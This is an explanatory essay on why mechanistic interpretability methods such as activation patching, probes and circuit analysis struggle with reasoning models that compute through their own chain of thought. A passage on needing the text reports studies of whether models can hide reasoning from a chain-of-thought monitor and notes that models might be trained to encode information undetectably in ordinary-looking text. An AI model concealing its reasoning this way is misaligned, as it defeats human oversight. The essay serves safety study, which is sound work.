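# Why Mechanistic Interpretability Methods Can Fail on Reasoning Models

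## What patching, probing and circuit analysis assume

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Researchers record the numbers a language model computes as it produces its output, alter some of them, and work out which parts of the network are responsible for which behaviour. Most of this work relies on three methods. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another to see what changes. Probing trains a small classifier to read information out of them. Circuit analysis combines such findings to describe the parts of the network that together produce a behaviour. Researchers developed all three methods mostly on short prompts, where the output of interest is a single word.

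Many leading language models no longer answer that way. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. This text, the reasoning trace (or "trace"), can run to thousands of words. The model picks each piece of it partly at random, then reads that piece back as input. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) write that traditional mechanistic methods often study a single run of the network, an approach they consider too fine-grained for models that consume their own output. Whether the older methods still give correct explanations depends on their assumptions, which are easiest to see on a prompt where the methods work.

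### One prompt, one forward pass

A competent model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers then revise one after another. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

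A layer has two working parts. Attention lets a position read from the vectors at earlier positions. The other part, a small feed-forward network called an MLP, works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the revision as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Because each part adds to a running total, it makes sense to ask how much each one contributed. Each position also attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at "Tower" depends on "The Eiffel Tower" but not on anything later in the sentence.

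After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. One run of the network, from the text so far to a probability for each possible next token, is called a forward pass. To get a second token, the software appends the first to the text and runs the network again. Each pass depends only on the network's fixed weights and the text.

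### Patching the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum

The model produces hundreds of activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt, from dozens of layers at each of about ten positions, and some of them hold the information that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual way to find that information, which takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and outputs "Rome". In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the clean run, and the remaining layers compute from there. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried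 information that distinguishes the two landmarks, in a form that later layers use.

In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 activation at "Tower" onto "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", at the same layer. Replacing this single vector changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". They also examine the copied vector with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and converts an intermediate activation directly into token predictions. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

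Most patches produce something less clear-cut than a flip, so researchers need a scale. The usual one starts from the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A difference of 2 makes "Paris" about seven times as probable as "Rome". The score of a patch is the fraction of this difference that it restores:

$$\text{fraction restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

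Suppose the difference is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has restored 5 of the 10 lost units, so its score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original behaviour. Researchers repeat the measurement for every layer and position to map where the information is.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits to the plain probability of "Paris" because logits add up in the same way as the outputs of the network's components. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that merely damages the model, and so lowers its confidence in "Rome", also scores well on the logit difference. When there is no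 obvious pair of answers to compare, researchers can use the KL divergence, which measures how much one whole probability distribution differs from another.

The result also depends on the direction of the copying. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore "Paris", while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give different results. If the output requires two components together, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the output. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the output, but corrupting only one has no effect.

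Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the tokens of the subject instead of swapping one landmark for another. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise on "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Across the 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

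Zhang and Nanda then repeated the MLP experiment with swapped subjects instead of noise, and the clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Peaks were two to five times as high with noise. They do not call the earlier result an illusion, and they found that swapping gave the sharper picture on some arithmetic tasks in another model. More recently, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reported the same two sites, the last subject token and the answer position, in all four models it traced, but it also used noise, so it does not settle the disagreement. Patching results therefore depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt, even when the prompt is only ten tokens long.

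### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and circuits

Patching locates information. A probe tests whether a simple rule can read it. To build one for the running example, a researcher collects the layer-20 activation at the last token of several hundred landmark names, labels each landmark as French or not, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{French}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

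comes out near 1 for French landmarks and near 0 for the others ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range). This is a linear probe: it reads one direction at one token. If it also succeeds on landmarks it has never met, the activation holds the information in an accessible form. For longer texts there is the attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight and pools their activations before it classifies.

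A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish techniques that observe an activation from techniques that intervene on it, and only the second kind gives evidence about use. Researchers often combine the two. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites Marks and Tegmark, who located representations of truth in LLaMA-2 by patching and then studied them with probes. Despite the limitation, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, which he finds boring and effective.

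A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features,

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where each $d$ is a fixed direction and each $f$ says how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so that nearly all the $f$ values are zero for any given activation. At "Tower" one would hope to see a handful of active features that a person could name, something like "famous building" or "place in France". The names come from people, who look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common.

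In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. The vector $v$ might be an SAE feature, or the average activation on Paris landmarks minus the average on Rome landmarks. Adding that difference at "Colosseum" should push the output towards "Paris". A steering vector is meant to work on any prompt, whereas patching inserts activations from one particular prompt. Steering is crude, but *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

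A circuit is a set of model components and connections claimed to produce a particular behaviour. The route Meng and colleagues proposed for the Eiffel Tower prompt is a rough circuit. It runs from middle-layer MLPs at "Tower", through attention in higher layers, to the final position. To check a circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with values from corrupted prompts and see whether the model still outputs "Paris". To check a single connection, they use path patching, which sends the copied activation to only one chosen component. An attribution graph is a related method that traces one output token at a time back through internal features to the input tokens.

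Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit that passes validation tests need not be the smallest one that would pass. They also describe backup components, which do little until a researcher disables the main component. In the case they cite, the backups then compensate for about 70 per cent of the loss, so an important component can look minor.

### Why the short prompt cooperates

These methods owe much of their success to properties of the Eiffel Tower prompt that are easy to overlook.

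These methods assume that the prompt is complete before the run begins and that nothing the model computes can change it. The experimenter therefore decides exactly what differs between two runs, which determines what the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about who leads which country reveals the components that handle the person, but not the components that make the answer a country, since both prompts need those equally. The results hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

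The behaviour also fits into one output token, so comparing "Paris" with "Rome" captures all of it. Lincroft and colleagues found this condition hard to meet when they designed exercises for beginners. A prompt that ends at a sentence boundary yields punctuation, an answer of several tokens yields a fragment of a word, and a stray space at the end of the prompt changes the next token. They write that the logit lens's need for a single predictable token "rules out most naturally written text". Patching is stricter still, because it needs two such prompts that differ minimally and lead to different answers.

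Patching also assumes that positions in the two prompts line up. Copying an activation from "Tower" requires knowing where to put it in the other run, so Zhang and Nanda replace the subject with another of the same length in tokens. Every position after the subject then matches a position in the other run that holds the same word in the same role.

The computation is also deterministic. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) describes what an ordinary model does as deterministic pathways through a single forward pass. If the patched run differs from the corrupted run, only the patch can have caused the difference, so one comparison per prompt pair is enough to establish the cause. Randomness enters only after the forward pass, when the software samples a token from the probabilities, and a researcher who reads the logits directly skips this step.

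Finally, these methods assume that a direction means the same thing across inputs. A probe fitted on some landmarks is useful only if the same direction stands for "French" on others, and SAE features and steering vectors rely on the same assumption. So does patching, since the later layers of the Colosseum run must process the patched-in vector as they would in the run it came from. Zhang and Nanda offer tentative evidence of what happens when this assumption fails. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", with the help of an attention head that links the second "John" to the first. Corrupting the second "John" with random noise pushes the activations outside the range in which the head works normally. The head then largely stops making that link, and a helpful component appears harmful on two of the three scores they used.

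### What changes with a reasoning model

An ordinary chat model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its developers then train it on example conversations, and usually also to give replies that people prefer. A reasoning model has an additional training stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the intermediate steps can take any form that helps the model answer correctly.

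*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the now dominant recipe for training reasoning models to DeepSeek-R1. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced unstructured text in a mixture of languages. They found that starting with supervised training on examples, a phase called a "cold start", fixed these problems. Other reasoning models, including many of the smaller open ones that interpretability researchers use, are trained by distillation, which means they learn to imitate the traces of a larger model.

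Researchers still dispute how much the extra training adds. Hu and colleagues report evidence that the base model catches up once it gets enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. They also report solutions that appear only after the training. Either way, a reasoning model is still a stack of layers with attention and MLPs, so every method described above still works on any one of its forward passes. The same survey lists linear probes that predict from particular layers whether an answer is correct, and SAE features and steering vectors that correspond to reasoning behaviours.

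But a single pass is a very small part of what a reasoning model does. Bogdan and colleagues studied a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics problems, and its responses averaged 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. An average response therefore takes about 4,200 forward passes, compared with one for the Eiffel Tower prompt. They chose problems that the model solves in 25 to 75 per cent of its attempts, so the same prompt does not always lead to the right answer.

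The ICLR slides for *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2026) list five reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret. The slides only name the reasons, but the way these models generate text explains each one.

1. Serial depth. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform, as Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box*; Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, start from the consequence that longer computations must pass through the written text.
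2. Randomness. The model draws each token from a probability distribution, so a prompt leads to a whole distribution of possible traces, of which any one trace is a single sample.
3. Discreteness. Each pass adds exactly one token from a fixed vocabulary to the text. A patch that raises a token's probability from 40 to 45 per cent is plainly visible in the logits, yet it would usually leave the written trace unchanged.
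4. Non-differentiability. Some fast tools, among them attribution patching, which approximates a full patching sweep, rely on gradients: the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. Drawing a token is a jump, and no ordinary gradient runs from the final answer back through it.
5. The unit of analysis, which carries a question mark in the slides. On a short prompt the parts to study are layers, positions and components. In a trace they could be tokens, sentences, paragraphs or entire lines of attack on a problem.

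Randomness, discreteness and non-differentiability all come from sampling a token. Always taking the most probable token makes the trace repeatable, but the choice is still discrete and non-differentiable, and the researcher sees only one path, which may not be typical of the paths the model takes in normal use. Researchers can also treat a finished trace as a long prompt and run the network over it once. The input is then fixed and the computation deterministic, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Such an experiment can explain why a particular token was likely given all the text before it, but it takes as given the text that a reasoning model had to produce for itself.

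Bogdan and colleagues choose as their unit the sentence, which is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Macar and colleagues suggest thinking of sentences as replacing intermediate activations, and they regenerate the trace many times from a chosen sentence, which they call resampling. The comparison is helpful but loose. Layer 20 at the last token of the subject exists in both the Eiffel Tower run and the Colosseum run, but the fortieth sentence of one trace may have no counterpart in the next trace the same model writes for the same prompt.

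## How a reasoning model computes through its own text

By the fortieth sentence of an average trace, a reasoning model has completed more than a thousand forward passes. The results of those passes can reach the current pass through the activations at earlier positions and through the tokens the model has written.

### Two routes from earlier tokens to later ones

Suppose the trace so far reads "17 × 24 = 408, so". At every layer, attention lets the newest position read from vectors the model computed at every earlier position, including "408". Since no position reads from a later one, these vectors never change, and the software stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them for each new token. The vectors at "408" may encode information that isn't written in the text, such as that the number is even or that it is larger than the problem allows.

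The other route runs through the written token. Once the software had sampled "408" (treated here as one token), the next pass looked up that token's vector and fed it into the first layer. This is the only way the last layer's output gets back to the first layer. The route also carries little information. A choice among 150,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, while an activation made of 5,120 sixteen-bit numbers takes up about 82,000 bits.

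*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. The paper calls the tokens the only carrier of state from one pass to the next. The model also keeps a cache of vectors between passes, but if the software deleted it, the next pass would rebuild the same vectors from the tokens. The text therefore determines what the model can compute next, although a person reading it sees only part of what the vectors hold.

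Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. One program writes down every number. Another computes two numbers per pass and writes only the second. A third adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it back. All three can reach 42, but only the first program's text shows every intermediate result at its true value.

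### Why unwritten computation runs out of layers

The attention route has a limit that follows from how the layers connect. The activation at position $i$ after layer $l$ depends only on activations from the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones:

$$h_i^{(l)} = F_l\big(\text{all } h_j^{(l-1)} \text{ with } j \le i\big)$$

Here $F_l$ stands for everything layer $l$ does, and $j$ runs over position $i$ and every position before it. Information starts in the vector that represents a token before the first layer. Each step moves it up exactly one layer and can also carry it thousands of tokens ahead. After $L$ steps, where $L$ is the number of layers, it has reached the top, and only a sampled token can bring it back to the bottom. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe these hidden paths as going only "up" or "right". The cache does not lengthen these paths, because an activation from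 layer 30 can feed only layer 31 and above, no matter how long ago the model computed it.

A computation that avoids sampled tokens therefore has at most $L$ steps in a row, no matter how long the trace is. Each sampled token allows another $L$ steps, so a trace of $T$ tokens allows up to about $L \times T$. Take a model with 48 layers and a trace of 4,208 tokens, the average length in the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues:

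- without passing through a sampled token: 48 steps
- through the sampled tokens: 48 × 4,208 = 201,984 steps, or about 202,000

The larger number is an upper bound, which a trace would reach only if every token depended on a result that the previous pass did not finish until its last layer. Much of a trace doesn't meet this condition. Predicting "to" after "in order" takes little computation, and a sentence that restates the problem adds no new step. The extra training also doesn't seem to deepen the computation within each pass. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the layers most important for mathematics are largely fixed after the first stage of training, and that reasoning models use about as much of their depth as their base models do.

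Counting layers is a crude way to measure depth, since one layer can do more than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. They look for the longest chain of additions, multiplications and similar operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run side by side add nothing to the chain, so summing 1,000 numbers takes about ten steps, because the additions can proceed in pairs. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they put the depth of one pass over $T$ tokens at no more than

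$$11{,}322 + 20 \cdot \log_2 T$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to other open models and finds that none of those that reason in text exceeds 17,000. The depth of a pass has grown slowly in recent years, and developers have got longer computations by letting models write more.

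The limit holds for ordinary transformers. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies $L$ by the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the loops repeat work at one position and pass no extra hidden state to later positions. Sheffield and colleagues note reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, may be built this way. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The limit does not apply to models that feed vectors instead of tokens back into the first layer.

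### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers small enough to show both routes. The models had two layers with one attention head in each. One task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The model reads the whole string and an end-of-input marker, then writes one answer for each digit, which is 1 if the number of 1s up to that digit is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1 0 1 1, it should write 1 1 0 1.

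When the model writes the third running answer, its newest token is the second running answer, 1, which enters at the first layer. The first attention head finds the end-of-input marker and retrieves its position. The model compares that position with the newest token's position and computes that it is on the third step. The second head uses the step number to fetch the third input digit, which is also 1. The MLP in the second layer then combines the running answer with the digit and outputs 0.

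Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. They derived it theoretically before finding it in the trained models. On a string of 29 digits, the first head attended to the marker and the second to the next digit to process. The arrangement works for more than one task. After training a model only to copy its input, they retrained only its second-layer MLP on parity, and the model reached 100 per cent accuracy.

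Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to the model's own earlier tokens to carry interim results forward. In the parity circuit, the previous result is already the newest token, so it reaches the next step by the token route, without an attention head. The heads use the attention route to fetch the piece of the problem that goes with that result.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. The toy models processed at most 32 input digits and always wrote each intermediate result as a single token in the same place. In a real trace, an intermediate result may take up half a sentence and appear anywhere. Cabannes and colleagues say that attention patterns in large models are much harder to interpret.

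### When the model needs the text

A network can compute the parity of 32 digits without writing any steps, by adding the digits in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on for five rounds. The written solution takes more steps, but each one is simple. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, widely believed conjectures imply that shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in reasonable time. If so, a transformer has to write down intermediate steps to solve a large enough problem of this kind.

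Large models also run out of layers on much easier questions. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model must first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. Pan and colleagues report experiments by Biran and colleagues in which early layers identified the intermediate person and later layers completed the second step. Many errors arose because the model identified that person too late, with too few layers left for the second step. Biran and colleagues then copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model a second attempt. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers. If the model writes "Stevie Wonder", the name re-enters at the first layer, and no researcher has to copy activations.

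The simplest way to test whether a model needs its chain of thought is to have it answer the same questions with and without one. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which a chain of thought gave large gains mainly on mathematics and symbolic logic. It often made little difference on questions of factual knowledge or common sense, and it lowered accuracy on some tasks.

Newer models can also do more without written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics without letting it write out any reasoning. It solved half of the problems that would take a typical competitor in AIME, an American school contest, about 3.5 minutes. The problem length at which models succeed half the time had been doubling every nine months. The model itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.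 Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, and they may not need written steps for some problems where it did.

If a model has to pass a computation through its text, hiding that computation from someone reading the trace should make the model less accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought. They looked for prompts that would let the model stay accurate while hiding the relevant reasoning from a monitor, a second system that reads the trace. The models struggled to do both. The result is reassuring about those models on those tasks, but it does not show that hiding is impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that developers could eventually train a model to do it, because a transformer can encode information undetectably in ordinary-looking text.

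A model may use its trace even when it could answer correctly without one. For example, a model that could compute 17 × 24 in one pass may instead use the product written in its trace, even if that number is wrong. Comparing accuracy with and without a trace shows whether the model needs the text, but it takes a separate experiment to show whether the model uses it. The model's use of the text can also vary within a trace, since it may settle on its answer long before it stops writing.

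### Filler tokens

Filler tokens can improve a model's answers. These are tokens without content, such as dots or the numbers in a count, placed between a question and its answer. Early tests on commercial models found no benefit. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues showed that transformers could learn to use dots, and that on certain tasks the dots worked as well as a chain of thought. More capable models benefit without special training. Redwood Research found that counting from 1 to 300 greatly improved these models' answers to questions with two or three steps. Brauer and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions rose from 18 to 34 per cent.

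This is consistent with the depth limit. The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no result back to the first layer, and the longest path remains $L$ steps. They do add extra positions where each layer can do more work in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* states formally that even with a very large number of filler tokens, a transformer stays within TC⁰, roughly the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, whereas written steps can take it further.

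Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the dots in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models solved short chains of equations with random numbers, which they could not have memorised. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points. Filler placed before the question did not improve accuracy on their tasks, as expected, because those positions cannot attend to the question.

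Without the dots, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed up to 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With them, that share fell to 3 or 4 per cent, and the answer position instead read from the dots, which had read from the question. The logit lens also showed intermediate results at the dots. When the model failed to add two numerical facts, both numbers usually still appeared there, but their sum did not.

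To test whether the model used these results, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the cached vectors at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The text at those positions was identical, so only the vectors changed. The first question's answer moved from about 96th to about 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The copied vectors therefore influenced the answer but usually did not determine it.

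Brauer and colleagues found a similar benefit in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, but only with its normal reasoning switched off. They also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. At the dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler. In written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. They caution that this is a visual comparison on one task. The same thing could still happen at the ordinary words of a reasoning trace, because a word such as "so" has the same layers above it as a dot, and its English meaning doesn't limit what those layers compute.

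### What sampling does to a small change

Suppose that at some point in a trace the model gives "So" a probability of 0.51 and "Wait" a probability of 0.49. The logit difference is ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. If a researcher patches an activation and lowers the difference by 0.08, to −0.04, the two probabilities swap. This effect is tiny compared with the Eiffel Tower example, where the clean and corrupted runs differed by 10.

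If the software always takes the most probable token, this tiny effect changes "So" to "Wait", and the model continues the trace from there. If the patch lowered the difference by only 0.03, "So" would still be slightly more probable, at 0.5025, and the model would still write it.

In normal use, the software samples by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and writing "So" if the number is below the probability of "So". If both runs use the same random number, the first patch changes the token only when that number falls between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens 2 per cent of the time. If each run draws its own random number, a patched and an unpatched run choose different tokens 50.02 per cent of the time. But two unpatched runs also differ 49.98 per cent of the time, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about the patch from one pair of traces.

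The effect is easier to see in averages. If traces that continue with "So" reach the right answer 80 per cent of the time and those with "Wait" 40 per cent, the patch lowers the model's accuracy from 60.4 to 59.6 per cent. This small change is an average over traces, each of which either continues as before or changes course.

The change can persist even when the token stays the same. If the researcher leaves the altered vectors in the cache, later positions can attend to them, as they do to the transplanted dots. If the software recomputes the cache from the text without the patch, the change is lost. Two experiments that apply the same patch can therefore get different results because they handle the cache differently.

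Gradients follow only one of the two routes. In a finished trace, they run from the final answer back through attention, but they don't capture how changing an earlier activation could have led the model to write something else. Sheffield and colleagues point out that ordinary training has the same gap. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the sampled tokens, but no gradient passes through a token into the forward pass that produced it. They consider this gap useful for oversight, because gradients that did pass through tokens could reshape them into signals that mean nothing to a human reader.

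Once "Wait" has replaced "So", every later forward pass has a different input. This changes the probabilities for the next word and may change the word itself, and a few sentences later the two traces can address different parts of the problem.

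## Activation patching when two traces do not match

A reasoning model that receives the question "What is 17 × 24?" could write either of these traces:

- Trace A: "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408."
- Trace B: "17 × 25 = 425. That is one 17 too many, so the total is 418."

Trace B goes wrong at the subtraction. To find out which part of trace A leads to the right answer, a researcher could try the procedure from the Eiffel Tower example, with trace A as the clean run and trace B as the corrupted run. The researcher copies one activation from A into B, say the one at "68", and checks whether B's answer changes from 418 to 408.

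### No matching position and no single output

To patch the activation at "68" into trace B, the researcher has to choose a position there. If every number, word and punctuation mark counts as one token, "68" is the eleventh token of trace A, so matching by position would put its activation at "too", the eleventh token of trace B. Matching by content fails because 68 does not appear in trace B. The researcher could match by role instead, but 68 is a partial product that the model is about to add, and the closest counterpart in trace B is a 17 that it is about to subtract.

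Any of these choices makes the result hard to interpret. If the answer stays at 418, the 68 may not have mattered, or the later layers may have been unable to use the vector in its new position. If the answer changes, the patch may have supplied useful information or may only have disrupted the run. Long traces make this worse, since one trace can contain a thousand tokens about an approach that doesn't appear in the other. Researchers can transplant the text of a trace into another prompt without matching any positions, but that tests the effect of the words, not the vectors.

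It is also harder to choose a score. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, comparing "Paris" with "Rome" captured the whole behaviour. Here, comparing "408" with "418" in the final answer would mostly test copying, because the total is already in the text by then. Scoring the token right after the patch doesn't solve this, because that token may be a comma. A researcher could add up the KL divergence over all later tokens, but that sum would also count changes in wording, such as "so" to "therefore", along with the change from 408 to 418.

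### Fixed or regenerated text

Even if the researcher finds a reasonable place for the patch, they still have to decide what to do with the rest of the trace, which may run for thousands of tokens.

One option is to keep the later text exactly as it was and run the network over it with the patch in place. The other is to delete the later text and let the model write it again. These measure different effects. Let $Y(a, t)$ be the probability of the right answer when the patched position holds activation $a$ and the text after it is $t$. Let $T(a)$ be the text the model writes when that position holds $a$, which varies from sample to sample. With $a$ for the original activation, $a'$ for the new one and $t_0$ for the original text, the effects are

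$$\text{direct effect} = Y(a', t_0) - Y(a, t_0)$$

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(a', T(a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y(a, T(a))\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many samples. Fixed text gives the direct effect, which reaches the answer only through attention. Regenerated text gives the total effect, which also includes whatever the patch does by changing the words. A researcher can isolate the part that travels through the words by generating text with the patch, removing the patch, and running the unaltered network over the new text.

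The direct and total effects of a patch can differ widely. Suppose a patch at "68" in trace A makes the model write 418 instead of 408 in 30 per cent of samples. If the text is fixed, the trace still contains "so the total is 408", so the model copies that number and the direct effect on the answer is close to zero. Scoring the total itself would reveal the change, but in a long trace the researcher would have to know in advance which token to score. If the text is regenerated, the wrong total appears in 30 per cent of traces. If the model corrects half of these errors before it answers, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. If it corrects all of them, the total effect is zero, even though the patch changed the computation.

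Regenerating the text also adds sampling noise. When accuracy is about 60 per cent, the difference in accuracy between 100 patched and 100 unpatched traces has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The small patch that swapped "So" and "Wait" in the previous section changed accuracy by 0.8 points. A researcher would need about 30,000 traces in each condition for an effect of that size to be twice its standard error.

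### Every reasoning token into one answer position

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, avoid the matching problem by patching every activation into the same place. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, on 32 problems from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems. In the clean run, the prompt contains an example problem with a worked solution, so the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the corrupted run, the example gives only the answer, and the model answers at once. Both examples use the phrase "The answer is", which gives each run one position where the model outputs its answer.

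For each token of the written reasoning, they then copied the output of one attention head at a time into the same head at the answer position of the run without reasoning, and recorded the result. The model has 24 layers with 14 heads each, so every token requires 336 patched runs. The run being patched has no reasoning text to hold fixed or regenerate.

They scored each patch in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far the patched run's next-token probabilities $P$ are from those of the reasoning run $Q$:

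$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It compares each distribution with the average of the two, which keeps the result between 0, for identical distributions, and ln 2, or about 0.693. The other score is the margin recovery ratio (MRR). The margin $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival, and

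$$\text{MRR} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{no reasoning}}}{m_{\text{reasoning}} - m_{\text{no reasoning}}}$$

This is the fraction restored from the Eiffel Tower example, with the best wrong answer in place of "Rome".

No single head produced a meaningful shift, so Dura and colleagues combined heads. They sorted the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as noun, verb or number, and averaged each head's effect within each category to reduce noise. They then patched the three best heads from every category together in one run. This lowered the average JSD from 0.387 to 0.242, which closes about 38 per cent of the distance to the reasoning run. The average MRR was 0.178. Results varied widely between problems, with a final JSD of 0.002 on one and 0.630 on another. On one addition problem the MRR was −0.31, meaning the patch favoured a wrong answer.

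Dura and colleagues repeated the patch with activations from the reasoning on a different, randomly chosen problem, to check whether it carried more than the numbers in the problem. The JSD still fell to 0.259, while the MRR dropped to 0.096. They conclude that part of what the heads carry is reusable across problems. However, activations from the wrong problem produced 88 per cent of the improvement in JSD but only 54 per cent of the improvement in MRR. Much of the JSD result could therefore reflect something general, such as how confident the model is when it states a number, and have little to do with working out this particular answer.

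Using random vectors instead of real activations did not reproduce the improvement. This control is weaker than it looks because the selection procedure had only one random vector for each head, whereas with real activations it could choose a word category for each head.

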